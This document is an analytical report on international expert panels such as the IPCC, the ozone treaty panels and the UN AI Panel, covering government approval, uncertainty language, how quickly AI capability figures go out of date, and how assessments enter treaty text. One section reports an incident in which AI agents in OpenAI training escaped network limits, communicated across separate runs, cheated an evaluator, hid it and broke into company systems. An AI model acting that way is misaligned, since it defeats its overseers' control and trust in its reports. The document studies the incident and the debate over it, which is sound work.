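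The 1992 climate convention is the supporters' best evidence. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, the General Assembly opened treaty talks that December, and governments signed the convention 18 months later. Hughes treats the convention as the measure of the IPCC's success, because the report gave negotiators a common understanding of the science. The report did not claim certainty, and it described unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect from observations as unlikely for a decade or more.

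However, the convention contained no binding limits on emissions, mainly because the United States refused them. A shared account of the facts helped governments agree that there was a problem, but not on who should pay to solve it. It is also hard to separate the effect of government approval from that of the science. The Montreal Protocol panels have influenced a much stricter treaty, though governments do not approve their reports line by line.

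Governments can approve a panel's report and still object to it later, as some did with the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Governments had asked for the report in 2015, and their delegates approved its summary in October 2018. The American delegation said at the time that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion".

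Approval did not prevent a dispute over the report within ten weeks, but the finding outlasted the dispute. According to the summary, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 in scenarios with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C. In 2021 all four countries joined the consensus on the Glasgow Climate Pact, which repeats the 45% figure. The United States had a new president by then, but Russia and Saudi Arabia had the same leaders as in 2018. Negotiators could use the figure partly because governments had approved the summary, so none could say that the figure came from outsiders.

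Since 2025 the United States has gone much further. In February of that year the Trump administration kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, China, and NASA ended its support for the staff of the working group on cutting emissions, which an American co-chairs. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention. American delegates had approved IPCC summaries for more than three decades. American scientists can still take part, and an alliance of universities has organised their nominations in place of the government.

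Approval seems to commit the officials who took part, and their ministries, more than it commits a later government. It probably matters most with governments that are reluctant but want to stay in the talks, as Saudi Arabia did. Hughes's account also suggests that governments begin to treat a report as their own well before the final session, because reviewing a draft makes ministries read the evidence, consult one another and form a position. A panel could get that benefit from draft review without giving anyone a veto.

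An AI panel's summary would go further out of date during the written review than during the approval session. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 9% during a two-week approval session and by about 43% during an eight-week government review. But written comments also led to most of the improvements in the summary that Mach and colleagues tracked.

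In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a council of 40 member states for the UN Panel. The council's powers would have included amending the report's language by a two-thirds majority, with dissenting opinions recorded in notes. This compromise would have prevented any single state from blocking a sentence. But it would also have let 27 states outvote the United States and China together on a finding about their own companies, and those are the two governments whose acceptance matters most for frontier AI.

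### Recording uncertainty and disagreement

Panels can often avoid a dispute over whether a claim is true by stating how sure they are of it. The IPCC's 1990 report did this in plain words, listing claims under headings such as "We are certain of the following" and "We calculate with confidence that". Later reports use *calibrated language*, a set of terms with fixed meanings.

The IPCC rates its findings on two scales. The *confidence* scale runs from very low to very high and combines the quality of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) with the level of agreement within the evidence and among experts (low, medium or high). The *likelihood* scale expresses a probability, and authors use it only when they can estimate one. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "about as likely as not" between 33 and 66%. "Unlikely" means 33% or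 less.

Fixed terms for likelihood let negotiators who know the scale see how a panel's confidence has changed without reading the chapters. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It rated the human cause "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" (at least 95%) in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal".

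Readers who do not know the scale are more likely to misread the terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested members of the public in 24 countries and found that they took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers next to the words reduced the misunderstanding. This matters at the UN, where delegates read such terms in six official languages.

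A range can also mislead if it leaves out what experts cannot agree on. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, because the IPCC saw no sound way to estimate them. The summary stated the exclusion, but many people quoted only the numbers. The 2021 report handled the problem better by giving a likely range and adding, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. That form would suit the more alarming claims about AI, where the evidence is thin and the harm could be very large.

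The UN Panel's July report has no comparable scale and uses "may", "could" and "likely" without defining them. It is most informative about disagreement in its chapter on the economy, which gives competing forecasts. One is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity in total over ten years, and another is that output will rise roughly tenfold if AI automates nearly everything. The Panel also cites a survey of forecasters in which most of the disagreement was about how economies would respond to a given level of AI, not about how fast AI would advance. This is useful to diplomats because it shows that more research on AI capabilities would not settle how economies would respond.

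The Safety Report uses scenarios for a similar purpose. In its scenarios, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. The second edition added forecasts based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

A minority statement can record the disagreements that remain. The seismologists of 1959 attached separate Soviet, British and American views to their report, from which diplomats learned little beyond who was on which side. A dissent is useful when the dissenters identify the sentence they dispute, give their reason, and say what evidence would change their minds. They should also say how many members share their view, or readers may think that one member out of 40 represents half the field.

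### One capability claim in three wordings

The length of software task that an AI agent can complete is a good example, because both AI panels have written about it. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR's figures were 4.9 hours at a 50% success rate and 49 minutes at 80%. Experts disagree about how far such figures apply to ordinary work.

The Safety Report of February 2026 states that AI agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. "Reliably" probably refers to a high success rate, since at a 50% success rate agents could already complete tasks that take several hours. Under the Safety Report's procedure, the chair and the writers could choose the stricter standard themselves. The report's sentence is short and clear, but it leaves out the 50% figure, which matters more for cyberattacks.

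The UN Panel reports a trend instead of a level. Its summary attributes the doubling time of four to seven months to "one study" of "certain software tasks", qualifiers that 40 people can accept. A chart later in the report suggests that the range reflects a change over time, with a doubling time of 6.6 months over the earlier period and 4.6 months since October 2024. If so, the summary makes a finding that progress sped up look like uncertainty about its speed.

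No government has approved a sentence on this subject, so the IPCC version has to be imagined. Suppose the authors propose: "AI agents can complete software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours." A country with large AI companies might ask for "in controlled tests". Another might want the success rate, and a third a reminder that most tests are in English. The approved text could then read:

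> In controlled tests on well-defined software tasks, mostly in English, the best public AI agent of November 2025 succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 5 hours (95% interval 3 to 10 hours; medium confidence). It did worse on less clearly defined work.

This is more than three times as long as the draft and clearly better. The result could also be much worse. If delegates expected a treaty to set a limit in hours, some would see the number as a concession and try to delete it, as delegates did with the income groups in 2014.

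A panel should rate the parts of such a claim separately, whichever procedure it uses. The rapid growth has held up when analysts varied their assumptions, so it deserves high confidence. The level in hours deserves medium confidence at most, because errors in the human timings could shift it by a factor of two. Confidence that the result carries over to everyday office work should be low. A member who disputes only the last part could then sign the rest.

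### The Panel's definition of AI

The most pointed public criticism of the UN Panel's agreed text concerns its definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the 40 experts agreed on wording that leaves out the people who make the technology. According to the July report, AI systems "perceive, learn and act", infer outputs from inputs, and learn from "experience represented by data".

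Salvaggio compares this with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act of 2024 restored "designed", but the UN Panel removed it again and does not mention objectives. Salvaggio thinks the change matters because other governments will copy the definition, and rules based on it may treat harm as something systems do by themselves. Salvaggio blames Bengio's focus on existential risk, arguing that it draws attention to what AI can do and away from the companies that decide how to build it.

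The Panel does not seem to have replied directly, but the rest of its report contains much of an answer. The Panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and finds that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval. Two weeks before the article appeared, Bengio told reporters that AI is "developed by humans under societal rules and incentives". The definition is also close to the OECD's 2023 wording, so it is unlikely to be the work of one co-chair.

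The best reply is that a definition of a technology does not have to say who is responsible for it. The EU's AI Act defines "AI system", "provider" and "deployer" in separate paragraphs, and places legal duties on providers and deployers. Objectives can also be implicit in the training data, which is a fair reason not to call them all "human-defined".

This answers the charge that the Panel ignores human responsibility, but it doesn't resolve Salvaggio's worry about copying. Negotiators often copy a definition from a report without the rest of the text. Anyone who uses this definition in a treaty would need to add developers and deployers, as the EU did.

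Outside reviewers could have raised this point before publication. Drafts of IPCC reports and the Safety Report go to experts who did not write them, whereas the UN Panel describes its July text as a foundation for wider consultation. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), so its members have time to add that people and companies design, train and deploy these systems.

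## How often the baseline must be updated

The UN Panel's next full report is due in 2027, and the Safety Report comes out about once a year. This pace would be very fast for a climate panel, but in frontier AI the figures in one edition are several times too low by the time the next one appears.

### A measure of ageing

Suppose that a capability doubles every *d* months and that a panel publishes an edition every *C* months. The panel also needs an *evidence cut-off*, a date after which it takes no new findings into the report, and this falls *L* months before publication. When the next edition appears, the evidence in the old one is *L* + *C* months old. The level it reported has meanwhile grown by a factor of

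2^((*L* + *C*)/*d*).

The table below gives this factor for three schedules. The first two doubling times are the ends of the UN Panel's range for software tasks, and the third is METR's estimate from November 2026.

| Schedule | *d* = 7 months | *d* = 4 months | *d* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, with a cut-off 3 months before publication | 4.4 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Every 10 months, with a cut-off 2 months before | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |
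| Quarterly, with a cut-off 1 month before | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |

The middle row is close to the UN Panel's schedule. The main chart of test scores in the Panel's July 2026 report ends in April or May (its two titles give different months), and the next Global Dialogue is in May 2027.

The formula assumes that growth is steady and that one number can describe the capability. Real progress comes in jumps when developers release new models, and a test score cannot keep doubling once it nears 100%. A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't mean ten times the danger. But if METR's human timings are all too long by the same proportion, dividing one level by the other cancels the error.

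The factor also gives the error at its largest, just before a new edition replaces the old one. Halfway through the year, a baseline on the table's yearly schedule would be off by a factor of 2.4 at the slower UN rate and 4.8 at the faster one. A new edition is already *L* months out of date on the day it appears.

For this reason, publishing more often is not enough. To keep the growth below a factor of two, the sum of *L* and *C* must be less than one doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and a cut-off one month before publication, a panel would need a new edition about every 11 weeks. If the cut-off fell more than 3.6 months before publication, no publication schedule would be fast enough. The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science had a cut-off of 31 January and came out in August, more than six months later.

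An easier remedy is to publish the growth rate along with the level, so that diplomats can estimate the current level themselves. This would have worked fairly well in 2026. Over the five months from July to December, the UN Panel's range implies growth by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, and METR's newer estimate implies a factor of 2.6. But an extrapolated level is a forecast, and the other side can reject it for that reason.

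### Cycles in slower fields

Panels in other fields can take years to write a report because their subjects change slowly. The atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide rises by roughly 4% in six years, so a figure from the last IPCC report is still usable when the next one comes out. The ozone layer also changes slowly, and the Montreal Protocol panels assess it at least every four years.

The next table shows what such intervals would mean for AI. It uses the slowest doubling time in the UN Panel's range and does not account for the evidence cut-off.

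| Body | Interval | Growth in AI time horizons over the interval |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 6 to 7 years | More than 1,000-fold |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 5 years between reviews | 380-fold |
| Biodiversity platform | 3 years for a typical assessment | 35-fold |
| Safety Report | 13 months between the first two full editions | 3.6-fold |
| UN Panel | About a year | 3.3-fold |

The larger factors are not predictions, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. They do rule out copying the timetables.

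The biodiversity platform is an intergovernmental body modelled partly on the IPCC. Its assessments usually take about three years, but it covers many subjects in turn. The first global assessment appeared in 2019 and the second is due in 2028, so the platform can take nine years to update a particular finding.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a more worrying case because AI is directly relevant to it. Its members review the treaty about every five years and must take new science into account. The last review opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next is due by 2027, so almost the whole public history of AI chatbots will fall between two reviews. In 2022 the members also set up a working group to strengthen the convention, partly by designing a mechanism to follow scientific advances, but they still have not agreed on what it should be.

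### The IPCC's dispute over dates

Governments can end up negotiating over the timetable, as they have at the IPCC. Its current cycle began in July 2023, and in January 2024 governments agreed to publish the final synthesis report in 2029. They then failed to agree on dates for the three main reports, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to cut emissions (Keating 2026, *Q&A*). By October 2026 they had failed at six meetings in a row.

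Many governments want all three reports published before the second *global stocktake* ends at a summit in late 2028. The stocktake reviews collective progress under the Paris Agreement and feeds into the next national climate targets. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on effects and emissions after the summit instead. The Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026) reports that China also supports this.

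The main argument for waiting is that a tight schedule limits who can take part. According to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, leaving them less than three years to finish the reports in time for the stocktake. India said it was concerned about the "meaningful participation" of scientists from developing countries. Saudi Arabia argued that small governments could not properly review several drafts at once. Russia added that the risk of relying on outdated research would be minimal.

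Supporters of the earlier dates answer that a stocktake without the latest science would be weaker. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty", and a government source from a developed country described some of the arguments for it as "quibbling". Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the meetings, notes that both camps cite the inclusion of developing countries in support of their position. A sincere worry about participation is hard to distinguish from a wish to keep unwelcome findings out of the stocktake, because either would lead a country to support the later dates. Kenya's position suggests that the worry about participation is not confined to oil exporters.

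At the October meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates reduced seven options to four. All four would publish the physical science report in April or May 2028. Two would publish the other two reports by October 2028, one would delay the emissions report to February 2029, and the slowest would publish both in 2029. Even the faster options would publish those two reports too late for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all the reports by April, which would have met that deadline.

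The talks resumed online in December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed on a 2027 budget but postponed the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026. The postponement misses that deadline, so the slower camp has got much of what it wanted by default. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

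The IPCC anticipated this problem. In 2017 its members considered shortening the assessment cycle to five years to match the five-yearly stocktakes, lengthening it to ten years with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven years and adding special reports. The task group that studied these options could not agree on one.

The same dispute would harm an AI panel more. The fastest and slowest of the October options would deliver the report on emissions ten months apart. In climate science, that delay could make the report too late for the summit but would barely affect its accuracy. In AI, it would also leave the report's figures several times too low. The UN Panel is better protected from such delays because its mandate requires a report every year, and its members can issue thematic briefs between reports without governments agreeing on a date. Governments can still slow it down through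 funding, and the IPCC also came close to failure over funding.

### Key Updates to the Safety Report

The evidence in the first full edition of the Safety Report was already partly out of date when the UK government published it in January 2025. Work on the report had finished on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science.

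Yoshua Bengio added a chair's note at the front, telling readers to bear in mind when reading the risk assessments that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished. He conceded that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of the results was out of reach. He also noted the limits of the results, since there was no public information yet about o3's performance on open-ended work.

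This worked because one person had the authority to write the note. Forty panel members would probably have taken longer to agree on it, and adding it to an IPCC summary would have required another round of government approval. But the rest of the report wasn't updated. A reader who wanted to know how o3 changed the section on cyberattacks, for example, had to work it out alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gained short supplements called Key Updates later that year. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for a single yearly report. They noted that the length of software tasks the best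 systems could complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. That growth implies a doubling time of at most 4.4 months.

At that rate, the time horizon grew about fivefold between the first edition's cut-off and the October update. Without that update, readers would have waited until the second edition in February 2026, when growth would have reached about ninefold. The second Key Update, on 25 November 2025, covered safeguards and risk management, so it did not shorten the wait for new capability figures.

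The October figures aged quickly too. Nine months later the UN Panel reported on the same three tests:

| Test | Around January 2025 | Key Update, October 2025 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from over 100 fields) | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 10% | 25% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75% | 85% | 95% |

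The table shows that capability figures go out of date at very different rates. By July, the October figure for science questions was slightly out of date, while the figure for mathematics had more than tripled. This is partly because scores on the science test were already close to the maximum. The sources also disagree about the starting point. The UN Panel gives 19% for FrontierMath in January 2025, almost twice the figure in the first column, which comes from Bengio, Clare and Prunkl. The two sources may have used different models or versions of the test.

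A slower report is still necessary alongside Key Updates. Planning for the second edition lasted from February to July 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The team then wrote the drafts and sent them through two rounds of outside review. Key Updates could not be published quickly if they went through the same process.

The second edition is also narrower than the first. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because the UN Panel covers them. The report does not present the narrower scope as a way to work faster, but covering fewer subjects should make it easier to keep current.

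### The UN Panel's first thematic brief

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July 2026, about two weeks after the UN Panel presented its report. The Panel published a brief about the incident on 21 September.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers events from May to July. During OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, AI agents got around restrictions on their network access and communicated between runs meant to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and a second company. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by METR and wider research.

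The Panel concluded that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do. It added that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider, but made no recommendations.

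Two months is fast for a UN body, and the Panel managed it partly by leaving out steps. The brief needed no outside approval, and the Panel released it as an "advance unedited version". The Panel will post later versions at the same address and list the earlier ones, so quotations from the brief should include the version's date. There are small signs of haste, such as a sentence printed twice in one quotation from a Panel member in the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

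Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) published the most detailed criticism, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They ask why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief, and why it presented the case as a problem of AI agents when poor security and weak oversight are familiar failures. In their view, the system did what OpenAI built it to do, because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical route.

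Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. They think it then forgets this warning, for example when it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. They would rather hold companies legally liable for the damage. The Panel does discuss liability, but mostly as a difficult question about causation and reasonable care. Finally, the critics complain that the Panel itself is opaque.

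The objection to the language is the most convincing, and outside reviewers or an editor could have dealt with it in a few days. A sentence about what agents "willingly" did gives a sceptical government an easy reason to dismiss the rest. Tucker and colleagues go too far, though, in treating the agents' written reasoning as little more than plausible text. Evaluators have used such reasoning to catch models cheating, and it can be useful evidence about behaviour whether or not the agents have minds.

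The two sides agree on more of the facts than the criticism suggests. Agents that take harmful shortcuts to a goal their developer set badly are a standard example of misalignment. In its press release, the Panel also calls overlooked "basic cybersecurity practices" the immediate lesson of the incident. The two sides disagree about which cause deserves more attention and whether a panel that may not prescribe policy should say more about who ought to pay, and more time would not have settled either question.

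The case for publishing the brief quickly is that governments needed the information at that time. World leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week, and American and Chinese officials had held their first AI dialogue there the day before the brief came out. Two days after its release, the Security Council met on AI and international security, with Bengio present. A polished brief in November would have missed all of this. Delegates would still have discussed the incident, but would have relied on company statements and press reports.

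A panel can get most of the benefit of speed at less risk if it separates its account of an incident from its interpretation. The sequence of events rested on company disclosures and METR's investigation, so the Panel could publish it quickly and correct it later. Interpretation depends more on judgement, and an early version is hard to retract once ministers have quoted it. The Panel separated what the incident showed from possible future developments, but it released both on the same day and in the same unedited form.

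However, a brief on one incident cannot replace a regular update of the figures, because steady progress may go on for months without an incident that prompts a brief.

### The July report in December

The July report began to go out of date almost immediately. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days after the Geneva meeting ended. Before that, OpenAI had limited the model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so American officials had a chance to assess it while the Panel was presenting older results.

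Five of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's statements can be compared with what was known in early December 2026:

| July 2026 | Early December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months | METR's latest estimate is about 3.6 months | Slightly too slow |
| The best score on FrontierMath is 88% | GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest level | Out of date |
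| Agents outperform human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours, but succeed less often on eight-hour tasks | GPT-6 Astra can complete software tasks that take a person about a working week | Probably out of date |
| AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory settings | Agents broke into real systems at two companies | True, but too weak |
| AI has trouble with complex, multi-step projects and factual accuracy | None of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on any task | Still holds |

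The doubling time held up better than the other numbers. The Panel had also written that if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Agents did so within five months, at least by METR's measure.

The two percentages understate how out of date the mathematics score is, because the July figure covered only the three easier levels of the test. A fixed set of problems also cannot measure an achievement like November's quantum computing proof.

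The Panel's example of AI systems violating safety instructions needed to be replaced with a stronger one within two weeks. The Panel supplied one in September, when Bengio said that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". A government that had read only the July report could reasonably have dismissed the danger as a product of artificial tests.

The claim about weaknesses has stayed accurate the longest, although it is the vaguest. Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work support it, but the best average score on those tests rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, so the claim may be out of date before the 2027 report. The Panel's point that developers control much of the evidence is also still accurate.

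A single evidence cut-off does not show how old each result in a report is, as the comparison on AI research tasks illustrates. The comparison matches results that METR published in November 2024 using that year's models, so it was probably about 20 months old when the Panel repeated it, while the report's newest figures were only two or three months old. Even at the slowest rate, the formula above gives sevenfold growth over those 20 months. The Panel warned that capabilities had improved since and that the results were "a floor, not a ceiling". That warning kept the statement from being wrong, but a negotiator could not tell from it how far above the floor the models already were. If the Panel had printed the test date and the models beside the claim, readers could have seen how old it was.

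## Carrying an assessment into treaty text

A technical baseline has no legal effect unless a rule refers to it. By December 2026 several of the UN Panel's July figures were out of date, but no government or company had to do anything differently, because no binding limit depended on them. The Montreal Protocol on ozone has the best-developed link between expert findings and legal limits. Between 1990 and 2018 its parties used that link seven times to change their obligations without ratifying a new treaty.

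### Adjustments and amendments

The Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

The UN Environment Programme's *Article 6*, the treaty's official text on reviews, requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years, beginning in 1990. The parties must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment and choose the panels' members and questions. The panels then have a year to report. Because the deadline is in the treaty, governments cannot put off a review by failing to agree on a date, as they have at the IPCC.

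An *adjustment* is a change to existing controls that binds all parties without new ratification. Article 2(9) allows parties to adjust the size and timing of cuts in chemicals already on the treaty's lists. It also lets them adjust each chemical's *ozone-depleting potential*, a number that compares the damage done by a tonne of it with the damage done by a tonne of CFC-11. For each group of chemicals, the total that the treaty limits is

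*L* = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + …,

where *q* is the number of tonnes of each chemical and *p* is its potential. A tonne of halon-1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. A scientific estimate is therefore part of the legal formula, although a new estimate counts only after the parties adopt it.

The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties then try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt it. Under the 1987 text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest consumers strong influence. According to UNEP, an amendment agreed in London in 1990 instead required the two-thirds to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. If an AI treaty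 used a rule like the original one, weighted by computing power, the United States would have a veto, since it has well over half of the known capacity.

The parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote makes it harder for one country to hold out. Under the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, an adjustment is "binding on all Parties" and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them. A government that dislikes the result cannot opt out without leaving the Protocol, which requires a year's notice.

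Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting's adjustments on CFCs took effect for everyone in March 1991, but its amendment, which added methyl chloroform and other solvents, took effect only in August 1992 and only for countries that had ratified it. Individual countries can take much longer to join. Governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate, and the United States ratified that amendment in 2022.

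### From a 50% cut to a ban

The first treaty limits on CFCs were a compromise, set before the panels existed. According to EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, the 1987 text required each party to freeze its consumption of the main CFCs in 1989, cut it by 20% in 1993, and reduce it to 50% of the 1986 level by 1998.

The parties convened the first panels soon afterwards, and the panels reported in 1989. The scientists found that even if every country obeyed the treaty, atmospheric chlorine would at least double during the next century from its level then of about 3 parts per billion. It would have to fall to about 2 parts per billion to close the ozone hole over Antarctica. The technology panel found that countries could cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. Negotiators needed the scientists' findings to show that the existing limit could not work, and the technology panel's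 to answer the objection that a stricter one was impractical.

On 29 June 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 and set interim cuts of 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997. The decision cites the Article 6 assessments as its basis and took effect on 7 March 1991, as the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records.

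The parties got their next assessment in 1991, less than four years after the last. The scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, where most people in rich countries live, in spring and summer as well as in winter. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the ban forward by four years. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that these adjustments, too, were binding on all parties.

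| Meeting | Assessment behind the decision | Limit on the main CFCs | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | None under the treaty | 50% cut by 1998 | January 1989 |
| London, June 1990 | 1989 | 100% cut by 2000 | March 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 1991 | 100% cut by 1996 | September 1993 |

Developing countries had longer to comply, and their ban began in 2010.

Adjustments can also be very small. In 1995 the parties lowered the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products and do much less damage to ozone. The change replaced the words "three point one" with "two point eight", as the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows. A country's limit is its 1989 HCFC consumption plus this percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption. For a country that had consumed the equivalent of 100,000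 tonnes of CFC-11 in CFCs and 1,000 tonnes in HCFCs, the limit would have fallen from 4,100 to 3,800 tonnes. The parties adopted the change on 7 December 1995, and it bound all of them from 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

The notice periods alone take about a year. That was fast enough for ozone, but at METR's latest doubling time, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold between the proposal and the day the new limit took effect.

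### Illegal CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was apparently making CFC-11 again, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys the gas at a known rate, so researchers can estimate emissions from how quickly its concentration falls. That decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Changes in the winds could explain part of this, but the researchers estimated that annual emissions had also risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

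Measurements from Hawaii suggested that the increase in CFC-11 emissions came from eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam manufacturers in China, and 18 companies confirmed using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used records from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

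CFC-11 was already illegal, so the parties had no limit to tighten. At their meeting in Quito in November 2018, they asked the scientific panel and the technology panel to report on the emissions and their likely sources, and asked countries to share what they knew. China inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. In 2021, researchers reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase.

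The panels played a useful but secondary part. Government and university scientists discovered the problem, and campaigners helped find the factories. The panels then gave the parties an agreed account of the evidence, so China was not answering to a single foreign laboratory. There was also a good deal of luck involved, because the emissions came from one of the few regions with stations that can trace such gases to their source. The origin of much of the remaining increase is still uncertain.

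Scientists could detect CFC-11 emissions from China without access to the factories, because the gas spreads through the air. An AI model leaves no comparable trace while its developer keeps it private, so verifying a treaty limit on what such models can do would depend far more on inspections, whistleblowers or the developer's own reports.

### How much credit the panels deserve

The ozone treaty is one of the most successful environmental agreements ever made. Countries have eliminated about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. In their 2022 assessment, the panels expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. But the treaty had unusually favourable economics.

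DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers backed international limits that year, partly because they feared that Washington would otherwise regulate them alone. The US government estimated that the 1987 treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On these figures, the United States had reason to act even if few other countries did. The treaty also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries' extra costs of complying.

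The order of events is another reason not to give the treaty's panels too much credit. Governments signed the 1987 agreement before the panels met, and the negotiators set aside the ozone hole because scientists had not yet settled its cause. In March 1988, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, days after a large NASA-led group of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning and that CFCs were to blame for the Antarctic hole. That assessment clearly mattered to the company, but it had no formal connection to the treaty.

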